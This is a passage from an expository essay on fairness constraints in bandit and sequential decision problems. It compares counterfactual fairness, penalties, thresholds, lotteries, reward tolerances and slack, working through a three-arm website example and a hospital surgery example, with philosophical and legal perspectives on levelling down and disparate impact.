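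They also simulated 100,000 applicants, with fewer educational opportunities and lower average test scores in the under-represented group. For every rule they tried, another policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class. Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, because it forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability b. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let p be the highest chance of admission that the policy gives to anyone, and take an applicant who has it.
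2. Had this applicant been of the other race, they might have had any test score. Fairness requires their average chance over those possible scores to be p too.
3. Nobody's chance exceeds p, so the average can equal p only if every applicant of the other race has a chance of exactly p.
4. Now take anyone of the first race. Had they been of the other race, their chance would have been p, so it must be p as things are.

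If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

The lottery result depends on step 2, where the counterfactual score is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that people keep their percentile when S changes. Admitting the top tenth of each race is then counterfactually fair, and because this is a threshold policy, it need not be dominated. The theorem does not cover this case, because it requires that an applicant's value as a member of one race does not determine their value as a member of the other. Nilforoshan and colleagues mention a similar exception, in which race shifts every score by the same amount, but expect such cases to be rare. Whether counterfactual fairness reduces admissions to a lottery therefore depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with data.

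### Whether a looser test escapes

The theorem does not apply directly to the tests that bandit researchers use. It concerns whether a person would have received the same decision, whereas the gap g_i concerns the reward under a given arm. Its rules also require exact equality, and the proof relies on slight changes in the population breaking that equality. A test with τ above zero allows for slight changes. If any of the click rates in the three-arm example changed by up to 0.01, B would still pass at τ = 0.10 and still serve women better than any other arm, so nothing would dominate it.

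The problem returns if τ is below the smallest gap of any undominated policy, because every policy that passes the test is then dominated. In the three-arm example the smallest such gap is 0.06, for arm B, so a site that set τ at 0.05 would have only dominated policies to choose from. In these terms, Nilforoshan and colleagues show that under their rules the smallest gap is almost never zero. They do not show how large it is, which someone choosing τ would need to know.

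### Replies to the theorem

The stakeholders in the theorem care about who gets in and who graduates. No value of λ represents someone who thinks it wrong for race to affect a person's chances at all. The theorem therefore proves that exact fairness means fewer graduates and less diversity, but not that this loss is too great.

The better policy may also be unavailable, because it usually needs a different threshold for each race. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) similarly concludes that, when fairness scores are based on how well each group does, the best trade-offs tend to use group-specific thresholds, even if a black-box algorithm applies them without its users noticing. Where the law forbids such thresholds, a college cannot adopt the policy that every stakeholder prefers.

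*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) accepts that fairness constraints can harm both groups and proposes instead to find the undominated policies first and then choose the fairest of them. In the three-arm example, this means discarding C and then choosing B. No alternative is better for everyone than the chosen policy, but the method does not limit how large the remaining gap can be.

*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) changes the fairness rule. Under its rule, benefit fairness, two people whom the decision-maker expects to gain equally from a decision must have the same chance of receiving it, whatever their S. This never conflicts with doing the most good on a limited budget, because the best policy selects the people with the greatest expected benefit and can break ties at the cut-off with the same lottery for both groups.

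In Plecko and Bareinboim's hypothetical example, a hospital can operate on only half of its cancer patients. The severity of the illness, w, runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by w/3. Women have regular screening, so doctors diagnose them earlier and their illness is milder on average. The policy that saves the most lives operates on everyone with w above one half, which means 75% of men and 25% of women. Benefit fairness allows this policy, but principal fairness does not, because among patients whom surgery would save, seven eighths of the men get it and only half of the women do. Plecko and Bareinboim object that doctors cannot identify those patients, so they cannot check whether a policy satisfies principal fairness.

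If the hospital thinks the effect of screening is unfair to women, it can cap the difference in treatment rates, for example at 20 percentage points, and treat the patients within each sex who would actually benefit most. Or it can estimate how ill each woman would have been without early diagnosis and rank her on that. The survival figures below are calculated from the example's equations.

| Policy | Men treated | Women treated | Extra survivors per 1,000 men | Extra survivors per 1,000 women | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients |
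|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest benefit | 75% | 25% | 194 | 56 | 125 |
| Difference capped at 20 points | 60% | 40% | 166 | 77 | 122 |
| Ranked on counterfactual benefit | 50% | 50% | 144 | 88 | 116 |

None of these policies dominates another, since each step down the table saves more women and fewer men. Closing most of the difference leads to three more deaths per thousand patients, and closing the rest leads to another six. Under the last policy, the hospital would operate on a woman with a severity of 0.30, whose chances would improve by 10 percentage points, and turn away a man with a severity of 0.70, whose chances would improve by 23.

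Actual practice can be unfair without any such justification. Plecko and Bareinboim found, in the records of 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston, that doctors were less likely to put women on mechanical ventilation than men with the same estimated benefit. Choosing the same number of patients by estimated benefit alone would have cut the difference in ventilation rates between men and women from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.9.

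### Levelling down

If the site requires τ = 0, it must choose C, which is worse than B for everyone. The best-known objection to such results comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Equality or Priority?* (1991), he distinguished the telic view, that inequality is bad in itself, from the deontic view, that it is unjust. If inequality is bad in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when nobody gains. Parfit considered this Levelling Down Objection fatal to the telic view.

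A site that may use S can level down even more purely. It keeps B for women, and gives men B about 45% of the time and C otherwise. Both groups then click at a rate of 0.60. Men's rate has fallen by 0.06 and women's has not changed, so the only gain is that the rates are equal.

Larry Temkin replies, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, that egalitarians can reject the principle the objection relies on, which is that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. Many people would see something bad in a world where the wicked flourished more than the good, even if nobody was worse off as a result. If justice can matter there without benefiting anyone, perhaps equality can too.

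A less ambitious answer treats fairness as one value among several, so that C is better than B in one respect but worse overall. Parfit (2012) argues that this doesn't rescue the theory, because a moral theory can be implausible in what it counts as a reason as well as in its final verdicts. That seems right as a criticism of the theory, but choosing an arm for a website requires only the verdict. Suppose each arm's score is its average reward minus k times its gap. A scores highest if k is below 0.21, B if k is between 0.21 and 1.33, and C only if k is above 1.33. At that level, reducing the gap by one point counts for more than raising everybody's reward by one point.

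The deontic view avoids the objection because it is about what the site does to people. Under A, a woman can complain that the site had an arm that would have served her better. Under B she has no such complaint, since 0.60 is the most that any arm offers her. She would still have clicked slightly more as a man, but the site could close that gap only by harming someone, without helping her. On this reasoning, a gap is unfair when the decision-maker could narrow it by helping the people it disadvantages. None of the formal definitions includes this condition, and it picks out B without requiring a value for τ.

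### A limit on the aim, or part of the aim

A utilitarian cares only about the total benefit, so would choose A. The formal problem, which maximises μ_i subject to g_i ≤ τ, instead treats fairness as a limit on how the site may pursue its aim. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints. He was writing about rights against force and theft and probably wouldn't have applied the idea to click rates, but the fairness limit has the same structure. With τ = 0.10, the site must choose B no matter how much higher μ is for A.

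A side constraint also differs from the goal of minimising unfairness. Suppose running A for a week would lead the site to a new rule with no gap and a high reward, which it could then use for years. Someone who wants to minimise unfairness would run A, but someone who accepts the constraint would refuse, because it is wrong to use this week's women for the sake of later ones.

Absolute constraints become hard to defend as the stakes rise. If the arms were treatments and the reward was survival, choosing B over A would mean 70 more deaths per thousand patients. A common compromise is to drop the constraint when respecting it would reduce the average reward by more than a set limit. This limit is separate from the fairness threshold τ. If the limit is 0.10 per person and the groups are equal in size, B remains the right choice because the price of fairness is 0.07.

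But the average loss rises to 0.206 when 90% of people are men, so the constraint no longer applies and the site may use A. A limit on the average loss therefore protects women least where they are fewest, which is also where reward maximisation gives their outcomes the least weight. The limit could instead apply to each person's loss. Each man loses 0.24 when the site switches from A to B, whatever the size of the groups, so a minority would have the same protection as half the population.

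### Claims, lotteries and the worse off

The philosopher John Broome bases fairness on claims, which are duties owed to particular people. *Treating Broome Fairly* gives his basic principle as "Treat equal claims equally". When claims differ in strength, fairness requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength. Visitors to a website probably have no claim to useful adverts, but patients may well have a claim to treatment. If the arms are treatments and everyone's claim is equal, C is the fairest arm. But treating nobody would be just as fair, so we have to weigh fairness in Broome's sense against other reasons. Someone who also cares how many patients recover would probably choose B, which satisfies the claims almost equally and leaves everyone better off than C does.

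When a good cannot be divided, Broome recommends a lottery, which gives each person a chance as a partial substitute for the good. If a rescuer can save either five people or one, and all six have equal claims, tossing a coin is the fairest procedure, although saving the five may still be right overall. When claims are unequal, each person's chance should match the strength of their claim. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that such chances are almost impossible to calculate. This difficulty does not arise when claims are equal, and Sharadin, in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, argues that their objection fails.

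This makes the admissions lottery look less absurd. If all applicants had an equal claim to a place, fairness would require giving them equal chances. The lottery fails only if better-prepared applicants have stronger claims, or if the number of graduates matters more than fairness.

No lottery between A, B and C can favour women, because none of these arms does. A lottery helps with arms D and E from the earlier example, which favour men and women respectively. Tossing a coin for each visitor gives everyone the same expected reward. If the site instead tosses the coin once and uses the chosen arm permanently, everyone has the same expected reward before the toss, but afterwards one sex's expected reward stays 0.40 below the other's. Both procedures would pass a counterfactual test carried out before the toss. On Broome's account they differ, because a chance of having a claim satisfied is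 only a substitute for having it satisfied.

Parfit's alternative to equality is to give priority to the worse off. Parfit (1997) discusses a case from Thomas Nagel in which a parent can give a large benefit to one child or a smaller benefit to a worse-off child. Nagel considers it more urgent to help the worse-off child. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing. Levelling down is therefore not better in any respect, so B is always better than C.

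Whether A or B is better depends on how much priority the worse off get. B is better only if, over the range in question, a click matters on average more than 2.4 times as much for women as for men. Mild priority, such as valuing a click rate at its square root, still favours A by 0.828 to 0.794. If only the worse-off group counts, which is the extreme case, B wins.

The counterfactual test is also odd by the standard of the priority view, because it ignores who is worse off to begin with. If S is family background, a tutoring programme can fail the test because it helps poor children more than rich ones, although the priority view would recommend it for the same reason.

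### Asking people what they would trade

The philosophical views disagree, and several depend on a number that the theory does not supply. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) propose getting that number by asking people which outcomes they prefer, and then finding the policy that best satisfies those preferences. They call this approach consequentialist because they judge a policy by its results instead of by a fixed rule.

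Their example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that wants to offer free rides to court because clients who miss a hearing may face arrest and jail. Offering rides where they raise attendance most per dollar favours people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. Using data on 22,283 cases, and assuming that a ride costs $5 a mile and guarantees attendance, the researchers estimated that an $80,000 budget spent this way would provide $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

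They score a policy π by

U(π) = expected benefit − Σ_g λ_g · |spending per person in group g − spending per person overall|,

where λ_g is the importance of equal spending on group g. To find out what people would trade, they surveyed a representative sample of 136 Americans about an imaginary town where Black residents live further from the court than white residents. The great majority would accept more missed hearings in order to give Black clients more rides. Both Democrats and Republicans wanted about half of the rides to go to Black clients on average, but opinions varied widely within each party.

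The researchers then simulated a bandit with three arms: a ride, a public transport voucher or no help. The budget averaged $5 per client. They set λ at 0.004, so that a $1 difference in spending on a group counts as much as 0.4 percentage points of attendance. They chose this value themselves rather than taking it from the survey. After each client, the learner updates its estimates of how well each arm works and recalculates the best policy. The table shows averages over 2,000 simulations of 1,000 clients each.

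| Learning method | Shortfall in spending per Vietnamese client, λ = 0 | Shortfall, λ = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | $3.36 | $2.21 |
| Thompson sampling | $2.19 | $1.21 |
| ε-greedy | $2.38 | $1.29 |

Thompson sampling chooses according to a random draw from the learner's current beliefs, and ε-greedy usually picks the arm that looks best but occasionally tries one at random. All three methods had much lower regret than a randomised trial. The benchmark for regret is the policy with the highest U, so it already includes the preference for equal spending. The penalty reduced the shortfall by about a dollar but left much of it, as expected from a mild preference.

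Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that their bounds on the data needed for a near-optimal policy were the same with or without the penalty, because the office knows what each ride costs. A penalty on the counterfactual gap would not have this advantage, since the learner would have to estimate the gap as well as the reward.

A more basic difficulty is deciding whose preferences should count. The survey asked the general public, not the clients who would miss their hearings, and averaging the answers hides deep disagreement. If most people had been happy to spend less on a minority, λ would have been zero, and the method would have found the best way to do so. Constraints exist largely to prevent this. But someone also has to choose the constraint, and a person who sets τ without looking at the consequences makes the same trade-off without knowing how much they are giving up.

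### An equal say

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, think that judging fairness by outcomes leaves out something people value. They cite a woman who left traffic court angry, even though the judge had dismissed her ticket, because nobody had listened to the evidence she wanted to present. In their version of the bandit problem, each choice of arm affects everyone, as when a town chooses a public project. A policy is procedurally fair if each of the N people controls 1/N of the probability of choosing an arm and places it on their favourite.

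Suppose the website has to use one ranking rule at a time for all its visitors. Men prefer A and women prefer B, so if the groups are the same size, the site uses each rule half of the time. Men then click at a rate of 0.78 and women at 0.55. Everyone has the same influence, and would have had the same influence as a member of the other sex, but the policy fails the test at τ = 0.10 because the click rates differ by 0.23. It is still better than C, since women do equally well and men do much better. If women make up only a tenth of visitors, the site uses B a tenth of the time and women's click rate falls to 0.51, so giving individuals equal influence does little to protect a small group.

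Caiata and colleagues prove that, for some sets of rewards, no policy can combine an equal say with equal outcomes, or with the highest total reward. In 7,776 simulated problems, though, their policy of giving everyone an equal say still averaged 97% of the highest possible total and scored 0.98 out of 1 for equality of outcomes. Policies that aimed at outcomes scored between 0.67 and 0.87 for equal say. In a test using 50 real voters' preferences over four options, with invented rewards for each rank, the equal-say policy achieved 90% of the highest total.

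The equality scores are weaker evidence of fairness than they look, because they are based on squared differences. For one man and one woman, the gap of 0.23 in the website example would score 0.95, and even arm A would score 0.84. In the simulations, every kind of policy averaged at least 0.97, including the one that maximised total reward.

Giving people an equal say also means ignoring how much they care. In an example from Caiata and colleagues, person 1 gets 1 from the first arm and 0.99 from the second, while person 2 gets 0 from the first and 1 from the second. Always choosing the second arm gives them 0.99 and 1. An equal say means using each arm half the time, which gives them 0.995 and 0.5, so person 2 loses half their reward for person 1 to gain 0.005. Caiata and colleagues regard such losses as a consequence of valuing representation for its own sake, not as a defect. Such a loss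 may be acceptable when a town is choosing a public project, but it is much harder to accept when the reward is surviving an illness.

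## Constraints, penalties and slack

A website that accepts some limit on unfairness still needs a rule for choosing arms. It could ban arms with large gaps, limit the average gap, subtract a penalty from the reward for every point of gap, take the fairest policy among those that earn nearly the most, or show someone the trade-offs and let them choose. To compare these rules, suppose the site knows every click rate in the three-arm example, where A earns 0.70 with a gap of 0.40, B earns 0.63 with a gap of 0.06, and C earns 0.55 with no gap. Having to learn these figures makes the problem harder but does not change what the rules mean.

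### Limiting each choice or the average

The strictest rule applies the threshold to every choice, so the site may only use arms with g_i ≤ τ. With τ = 0.10, it gives everyone B and earns 0.63. Huh and colleagues use this kind of benchmark for their learner, taking for each person the action with the highest reward among those within the threshold.

B leaves 0.04 of the permitted gap unused. A looser rule limits only the average gap, which lets the site hold a lottery between A and B. If it uses A with probability p, the average gap is

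0.40p + 0.06(1 − p) = 0.06 + 0.34p,

which reaches 0.10 when p is 2/17, or about 0.118. The reward is then 0.63 + 0.07p, or about 0.638. Chen and colleagues measure regret against the best lottery of this kind, and point out that it may include choices that break the threshold. By that standard, a site that always uses B loses 82 clicks per 10,000 visitors.

Compared with giving everyone B, the lottery brings in 141 more clicks from 5,000 men and 59 fewer from 5,000 women, for a net gain of 82.

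Whether it is fair that some women still get A depends partly on how often each woman comes back. A woman who visits every day gets A about twice in 17 visits, so her average gap will be close to 0.10. But a patient treated only once has no later rounds to make up for a bad draw. Lotteries also seem fairest when something is scarce, and the site could give B to everyone. It gives some women A only because men click more under A.

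The average gap can mean two things. Chen and colleagues average the absolute gaps of the arms, while Huang and colleagues compare the expected reward of the whole policy under each value of S. The two measures agree for A and B, which both favour men. They differ for a coin toss between arms D and E from the earlier example, which favour opposite sexes. The policy's gap is zero, but the average of the two absolute gaps is still 0.40, so the coin toss fails Chen and colleagues' version.

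### The frontier and the penalty

For each τ, there is a policy with the highest reward among those whose average gap is at most τ. Plotting these rewards against τ gives the frontier. In the example it consists of straight lines:

- from τ = 0 to 0.06, the reward is 0.55 + (0.08/0.06)·τ;
- from τ = 0.06 to 0.40, it is 0.63 + (0.07/0.34)·(τ − 0.06);
- above 0.40, it stays at 0.70.

| τ | Best policy | Reward |
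|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | 0.550 |
| 0.03 | B half the time, otherwise C | 0.590 |
| 0.06 | B | 0.630 |
| 0.10 | A 12% of the time, otherwise B | 0.638 |
| 0.20 | A 41% of the time, otherwise B | 0.659 |
| 0.40 | A | 0.700 |

Each line joins two arms, so no row mixes more than two. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves a similar result for problems in which choices also affect later rounds. In those problems, the best constrained policy is a random mixture of at most two deterministic policies.

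The slope of the frontier is the reward the site gains per unit increase in τ. Below 0.06 the slope is 1.33, so raising τ by 0.01 adds about 13 clicks per thousand visitors. Above 0.06 the slope is 0.206, and the same increase adds about 2.

These slopes reappear if the site replaces the threshold with a penalty and chooses the policy with the highest value of

μ − λ·g,

where λ is the number of points of reward that the site would give up to reduce the gap by one point. This is the score from the discussion of levelling down, with λ in place of k. The choice changes from A to B when 0.70 − 0.40λ = 0.63 − 0.06λ, at λ = 0.206, and from B to C at 1.33, so the switching points are the two slopes of the frontier. B is the best choice over a wide range of λ because the frontier bends sharply there.

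A site that starts with a threshold can search for the λ that matches it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes raising λ gradually until the policy meets the constraint. With τ = 0.10, the site would start with A and keep it until λ passed 0.206. It would then switch to B, and the gap would drop from 0.40 to 0.06, skipping 0.10. At exactly 0.206, A, B and every mixture of the two have the same score, so the penalty gives the site no reason to use A two times in 17 rather than always or never.

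*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed penalty will produce the best constrained policy. That policy may have to be random, while a penalised problem always has a deterministic solution. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example in which the best constrained policy takes one action with probability 2/3.

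The matching λ gives the right reward, though. If λ multiplies the gap minus the permitted 0.10, A scores 0.70 − 0.206 × 0.30 and B scores 0.63 + 0.206 × 0.04. Both equal 0.638, the reward from the best lottery. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the two values agree for a broad class of constrained learning problems. The agreement depends on allowing lotteries. If the site must use one arm for everyone, it can earn at most 0.63 within the threshold.

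The site can recover the lottery by adding a small multiple of g − τ to λ after every round. Each use of A raises λ in proportion to 0.30, and each use of B lowers it in proportion to 0.04. These changes balance when the site uses B 15 times for every two uses of A, so λ hovers around 0.206 and A's share settles at 2/17. Chen and colleagues' learner adjusts its penalty in much the same way, using estimates in place of the true gaps.

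Some arms can be the best choice under a threshold but never under a penalty. Suppose the site adds arm F, which gets clicks from 75% of men and 55% of women, for an average of 0.65 and a gap of 0.20. If the site must use one arm for everyone and sets τ = 0.20, F is the best choice. No value of λ selects F, because it lies below the line between A and B. A lottery between A and B with the same gap of 0.20 would use A 41% of the time and give both sexes a higher click rate than F does. If lotteries are unacceptable, a site that relies on a penalty will miss F, even though it is the best single arm that meets the threshold.

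### A tolerance for lost reward

The site could instead put the slack on the reward, by choosing how far below the maximum it will go and taking the policy with the smallest gap within that limit. With a reward tolerance of 0.07, it must earn at least 0.63, and the fairest policy that does so is B. With a tolerance of 0.05, it must earn at least 0.65. If it has to use one arm for everyone, only A earns that much, so the gap stays at 0.40. If it can use a lottery, it gives A to 29% of visitors and B to the rest, which reduces the gap to 0.157.

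Under this rule, the decision-maker uses the same frontier but starts from the reward and reads off the gap. A tolerance of about 0.062 gives the same lottery as τ = 0.10. In practice, the decision-maker knows in advance how much reward is at stake but not how unfair the result will be.

A generous tolerance can also do harm. With a tolerance of 0.10, the fairest lottery uses B 62.5% of the time and C otherwise. This narrows the gap from 0.06 to 0.0375 but lowers men's click rate from 0.66 to 0.62 and women's from 0.60 to 0.58. The rule uses the whole tolerance whenever that narrows the gap, even if everyone ends up worse off. The site can prevent this by considering only policies that no other policy dominates.

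### When circumstances change

While the click rates stay the same, the site can choose settings that make several of these rules lead to the same arm. The rules lead to different arms when the click rates change and the site doesn't update the settings. The table compares the rules in three situations, with the reward tolerance applied to single arms.

| Situation | Limit on each choice, τ = 0.10 | Limit on the average, τ = 0.10 | Penalty, λ = 0.5 | Reward tolerance, 0.10 |
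|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | B | A 12%, B 88% | B | B |
| Men become 90% of visitors | B | A 12%, B 88% | A | A |
| B's gap rises to 0.11, same average | C | B 91%, C 9% | B | B |

When 90% of visitors are men, A's lead in reward over B grows from 0.07 to 0.206, while the difference between their gaps stays at 0.34. The penalty therefore switches to selecting A unless λ is above 0.61. The reward tolerance also stops selecting B, as the limit on the average loss did earlier. Both thresholds still protect women.

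The threshold on each choice does worse in the last row. B's gap is only 0.01 too large, but the site has to drop B and use C. Women's click rate falls from 0.575 to 0.55 and men's from 0.685 to 0.55. Limiting the average avoids most of this loss, since the site can keep using B 91% of the time and get an average click rate of 0.623.

A threshold caps the gap regardless of how much reward is lost, whereas a penalty fixes how much reward the site will give up per unit of gap and lets the gap vary. A threshold is therefore safer if the gap should stay small however much money is at stake, provided someone checks what happens to arms near the threshold. If the site chose λ only to get a gap below 0.10, it needs to recalculate λ whenever its arms or visitors change.

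### Showing the whole frontier

With all of these rules, someone must choose a number before seeing its consequences. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) argues that people find this hard. In its framework, a learner treats reward and fairness as separate aims and produces a range of policies, none of which is worse than another policy on every aim. The people responsible then compare these policies and choose one. A single neural network represents the whole range. It takes the desired reward and fairness as inputs and is trained to choose actions that achieve them.

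Cimpean and colleagues tried this in two simulations. In one, an employer builds a team of 100 people from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. Policies that aimed only at reward did well on fairness between men and women, and aiming for more of this fairness reduced the reward only slightly. The reward-only policies did worse on individual fairness, meaning similar treatment of similar applicants. In the other, a credit card company decides which payments to check for fraud, and its customers come from two continents with different fraud rates. The trade-offs were larger in this simulation, and policies with almost the same reward differed greatly on some measures of group fairness.

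The choice of measures affects what people see. Cimpean and colleagues used two measures of individual fairness, and policies that did well on one often did badly on the other. Neither measure is counterfactual, and they note that a counterfactual test is possible only where the causal relationships are known. There were also too many policies to display, so they picked a representative sample, and whoever picks the sample influences the decision.

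In the three-arm example, the chart would show that moving from A to B closes most of the gap, and that two people who disagree widely about the value of fairness could still agree on B. The chart doesn't show who should choose. If the site's owners decide alone, they may pick the gap that suits their budget.

### Four kinds of slack

Writers on constrained choice use the word "slack" and related terms for several quantities.

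| Quantity | What it measures | What determines it | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness threshold τ | Largest gap that counts as fair | Decision-maker | 0.10 |
| Slater margin δ | How far inside the threshold some policy can stay | τ and the available arms | 0.10, because C has no gap |
| Tightening ε | Safety margin that the learner keeps from the threshold | Designer of the learner | 0.04 |
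| Reward tolerance | How much reward the site will give up | Decision-maker | 0.07 |

The problem determines the Slater margin, so nobody can choose it directly. The policy that provides the margin need not be a good one. Here C provides it, although the site would rather use B. Without C, B would provide a margin of only 0.04.

The margin limits how much reward the site can gain by loosening the threshold. If a safe policy earns v₀ and has a margin of δ, and the best fair policy earns v, then

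λ ≤ (v − v₀)/δ,

as *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) shows. The frontier gets flatter as τ rises, so its slope at τ cannot exceed its average slope on the way there. C gives a bound of 0.088/0.10 = 0.88. B gives 0.0082/0.04 = 0.206, which is the exact slope. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses the simpler bound 1/δ, which is 10 here. A designer needs such a bound to know how large a penalty the learner might have to apply. If the margin were only 0.001, the simple bound would be 1,000.

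When τ = 0, the margin is always zero, because no gap can be smaller than zero. Chen and colleagues state their guarantees for τ ≥ 0, but they also assume a positive margin, so the guarantees do not cover exact equality. *Towards Fair Sequential Decision-Making* gives guarantees for a similar learner without that assumption.

Tightening the threshold protects against errors but reduces reward. With ε = 0.04, the learner uses a threshold of 0.06 and always chooses B. It earns 0.63 per round instead of 0.638, a loss of about 0.008, which equals the slope of the frontier times ε. With a fixed ε, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. If ε shrinks as T grows, for example as 4/√T, the total loss grows only with the square root of T.

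| Rounds | Loss with ε = 0.04 | Loss with ε = 4/√T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 82 clicks | 82 clicks |
| 1,000,000 | 8,235 clicks | 824 clicks |
| 100,000,000 | 823,529 clicks | 8,235 clicks |

A larger margin can reduce reward much more. With ε = 0.07, the learner works to a threshold of 0.03, which is past the bend in the frontier. The learner then has to use C half the time, and the loss per round rises from 0.008 to 0.048. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* that a fair policy still exists after tightening as long as ε is smaller than δ.

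The definition of regret can hide this loss. Always using B has no regret against the best policy for the tightened threshold of 0.06, but a regret of 0.008 per round against the best policy for τ = 0.10. Chen and colleagues bound the tightened learner's regret against the tightened benchmark.

### Whether fair rounds can make up for unfair ones

There are two ways to add up violations over many rounds. One adds g − τ in every round, so a round inside the threshold counts as negative. The other adds only the positive amounts. Over 17 rounds with two uses of A, each 0.30 above the threshold, and 15 of B, each 0.04 below it, the signed total is 2 × 0.30 − 15 × 0.04 = 0, while the sum of the positive amounts is 0.60.

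Huh and colleagues count only positive amounts of violation, and they point out that Chen and colleagues use the signed total. *Reduced Network Cumulative Constraint Violation for Distributed Bandit Convex Optimization* (2024) also describes the positive-only sum as stricter, because the signed total lets rounds with large margins compensate for violations in many others. One of Chen and colleagues' main results is that a suitable ε can bring cumulative violations down to zero, but because they use the signed total, this does not mean that everybody got a fair arm.

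The order of choices also matters, because a site could give A to its first 2,000 visitors and B to the next 15,000 and still end with a signed total of zero. Liu and colleagues begin with a stricter requirement, that the running total must satisfy the constraint at every point. The site would then have to give B to enough visitors to offset each use of A in advance. They measure regret against a policy that only has to meet the constraint in total, which they describe as the least restrictive version and therefore the one with the highest reward.

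Allowing such offsets makes sense if the same people take part in all the rounds. It makes much less sense if each round involves someone new, because a woman who gets A gains nothing when later visitors get B. The positive-only sum suits that case better, but it still doesn't show how violations are distributed. One person with a gap of 0.40 adds 0.30 to the total, and thirty people with gaps of 0.11 each together add the same amount.

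Cimpean and colleagues face a related choice because they calculate fairness over a window of recent decisions. If the window is long, the learner tends to choose new actions that compensate for old ones, and decisions within any shorter period may be unfair. But fairness within each short window does not guarantee fairness over the year. They also tried giving older decisions less weight, which avoids a sudden cut-off but still requires someone to choose how quickly the weights decrease.

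### Choosing τ

Gao and Feng say that the threshold depends on the problem and that platforms and social conditions will influence it. Published experiments offer little more guidance. Huh and colleagues use τ = 0.05 in one simulation and 0.001 in another, but chose these values to test algorithms.

The most natural starting point for choosing τ is what the reward means to people. A gap of 0.01 in the click rate on shoe adverts hardly matters, while the same gap in survival rate means ten more deaths per thousand patients. This suggests setting τ separately for each kind of decision and consulting people whom the gap would disadvantage.

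Statistical precision is a poor basis for choosing τ, because a site that set τ equal to its margin of error could loosen the standard by collecting less data. A site cannot enforce a threshold much smaller than that margin, which is about 0.05 with 770 visitors from each group, so it is better to decide on τ first and then collect enough data to test it.

The frontier can also help in choosing a threshold. In the example it bends at 0.06, and any lower threshold makes both men and women worse off. But the bend depends on which arms are available. If the site improved C so that 62% of men and 62% of women clicked, a lottery between A and C with the same gap as B would get slightly more clicks than B, and the bend at 0.06 would disappear.

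A site could also borrow an existing standard. Gao and Feng mention the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a sign of possible discrimination. The rule is a guideline, not a legal test. Applied to click rates, it rejects A, where the women's rate is 56% of the men's, and accepts B, where it is 91%. But the rule does not correspond to a single τ, because the gap it allows depends on the click rates. It allows a gap of 0.13 if men click at a rate of 0.66, but only 0.024 if they click at a rate of 0.12. Borrowing the rule also does not justify the choice of 80%.

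### When no arm is fair

A strict threshold may rule out every arm. Gao and Feng's algorithm then reports that it has found no fair arm, which is a useful warning, but a hospital would still have to decide what to do with the next patient. Huh and colleagues assume that a fair action always exists. In one simulation, they follow Chen and colleagues in discarding cases until at least 12 of the 20 available actions are fair, so the results show little about what happens when fair options are scarce.

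When a learner in those experiments finds no action that could be fair, it picks one at random. That is a poor rule for real decisions. If the site had only A and B and set τ = 0.05, choosing at random would produce an average gap of 0.23, while always using B would produce a gap of 0.06.

Choosing the arm with the smallest gap works in that case but can greatly reduce reward in others. Suppose the only options are A and G, and G gets clicks from 10% of men and 2% of women. G's gap is 0.08, much smaller than A's, but switching to it would cut women's click rate from 0.50 to 0.02. Penalising the gap works better because reward still counts, so G would be chosen only if λ were above 2.

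A website can always pass the test by showing no adverts, since everyone then clicks zero times. That a fair option exists therefore proves very little. In medicine, even doing nothing may fail the test, because S can affect how well people recover without treatment. If every available arm is unfair, it is often most useful to look for new ones. US discrimination law has encouraged a similar search.

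### Less discriminatory alternatives

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended that. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes how this has worked under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment:

1. The person suing shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity.
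2. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

The last step resembles the reward tolerance because it depends on whether the employer could achieve its purpose with a smaller disparity. The main difference is that under Title VII an employee has to find an alternative and prove that it works, whereas under the reward tolerance the decision-maker compares all the available policies and takes the fairest. The law also compares what happened to different groups, while the counterfactual test compares the same person under two values of S.

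The size of the tolerance corresponds, in law, to how much worse an alternative practice is allowed to be than the one being challenged. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, took the position that the alternative must be equally effective, which amounts to a tolerance of zero. Under that standard, if A and B were hiring practices, an employee who challenged A could not rely on B, because B earns 0.07 less. She could win only by finding an alternative with A's reward and a smaller gap.

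Exact equality is also impossible to verify. With 1,000 people for each arm and success rates like those of A and B, the difference between the averages is uncertain by about 0.04 in either direction, so an equally good alternative may look worse in the data. Since the employee has to prove her case, this uncertainty favours the employer.

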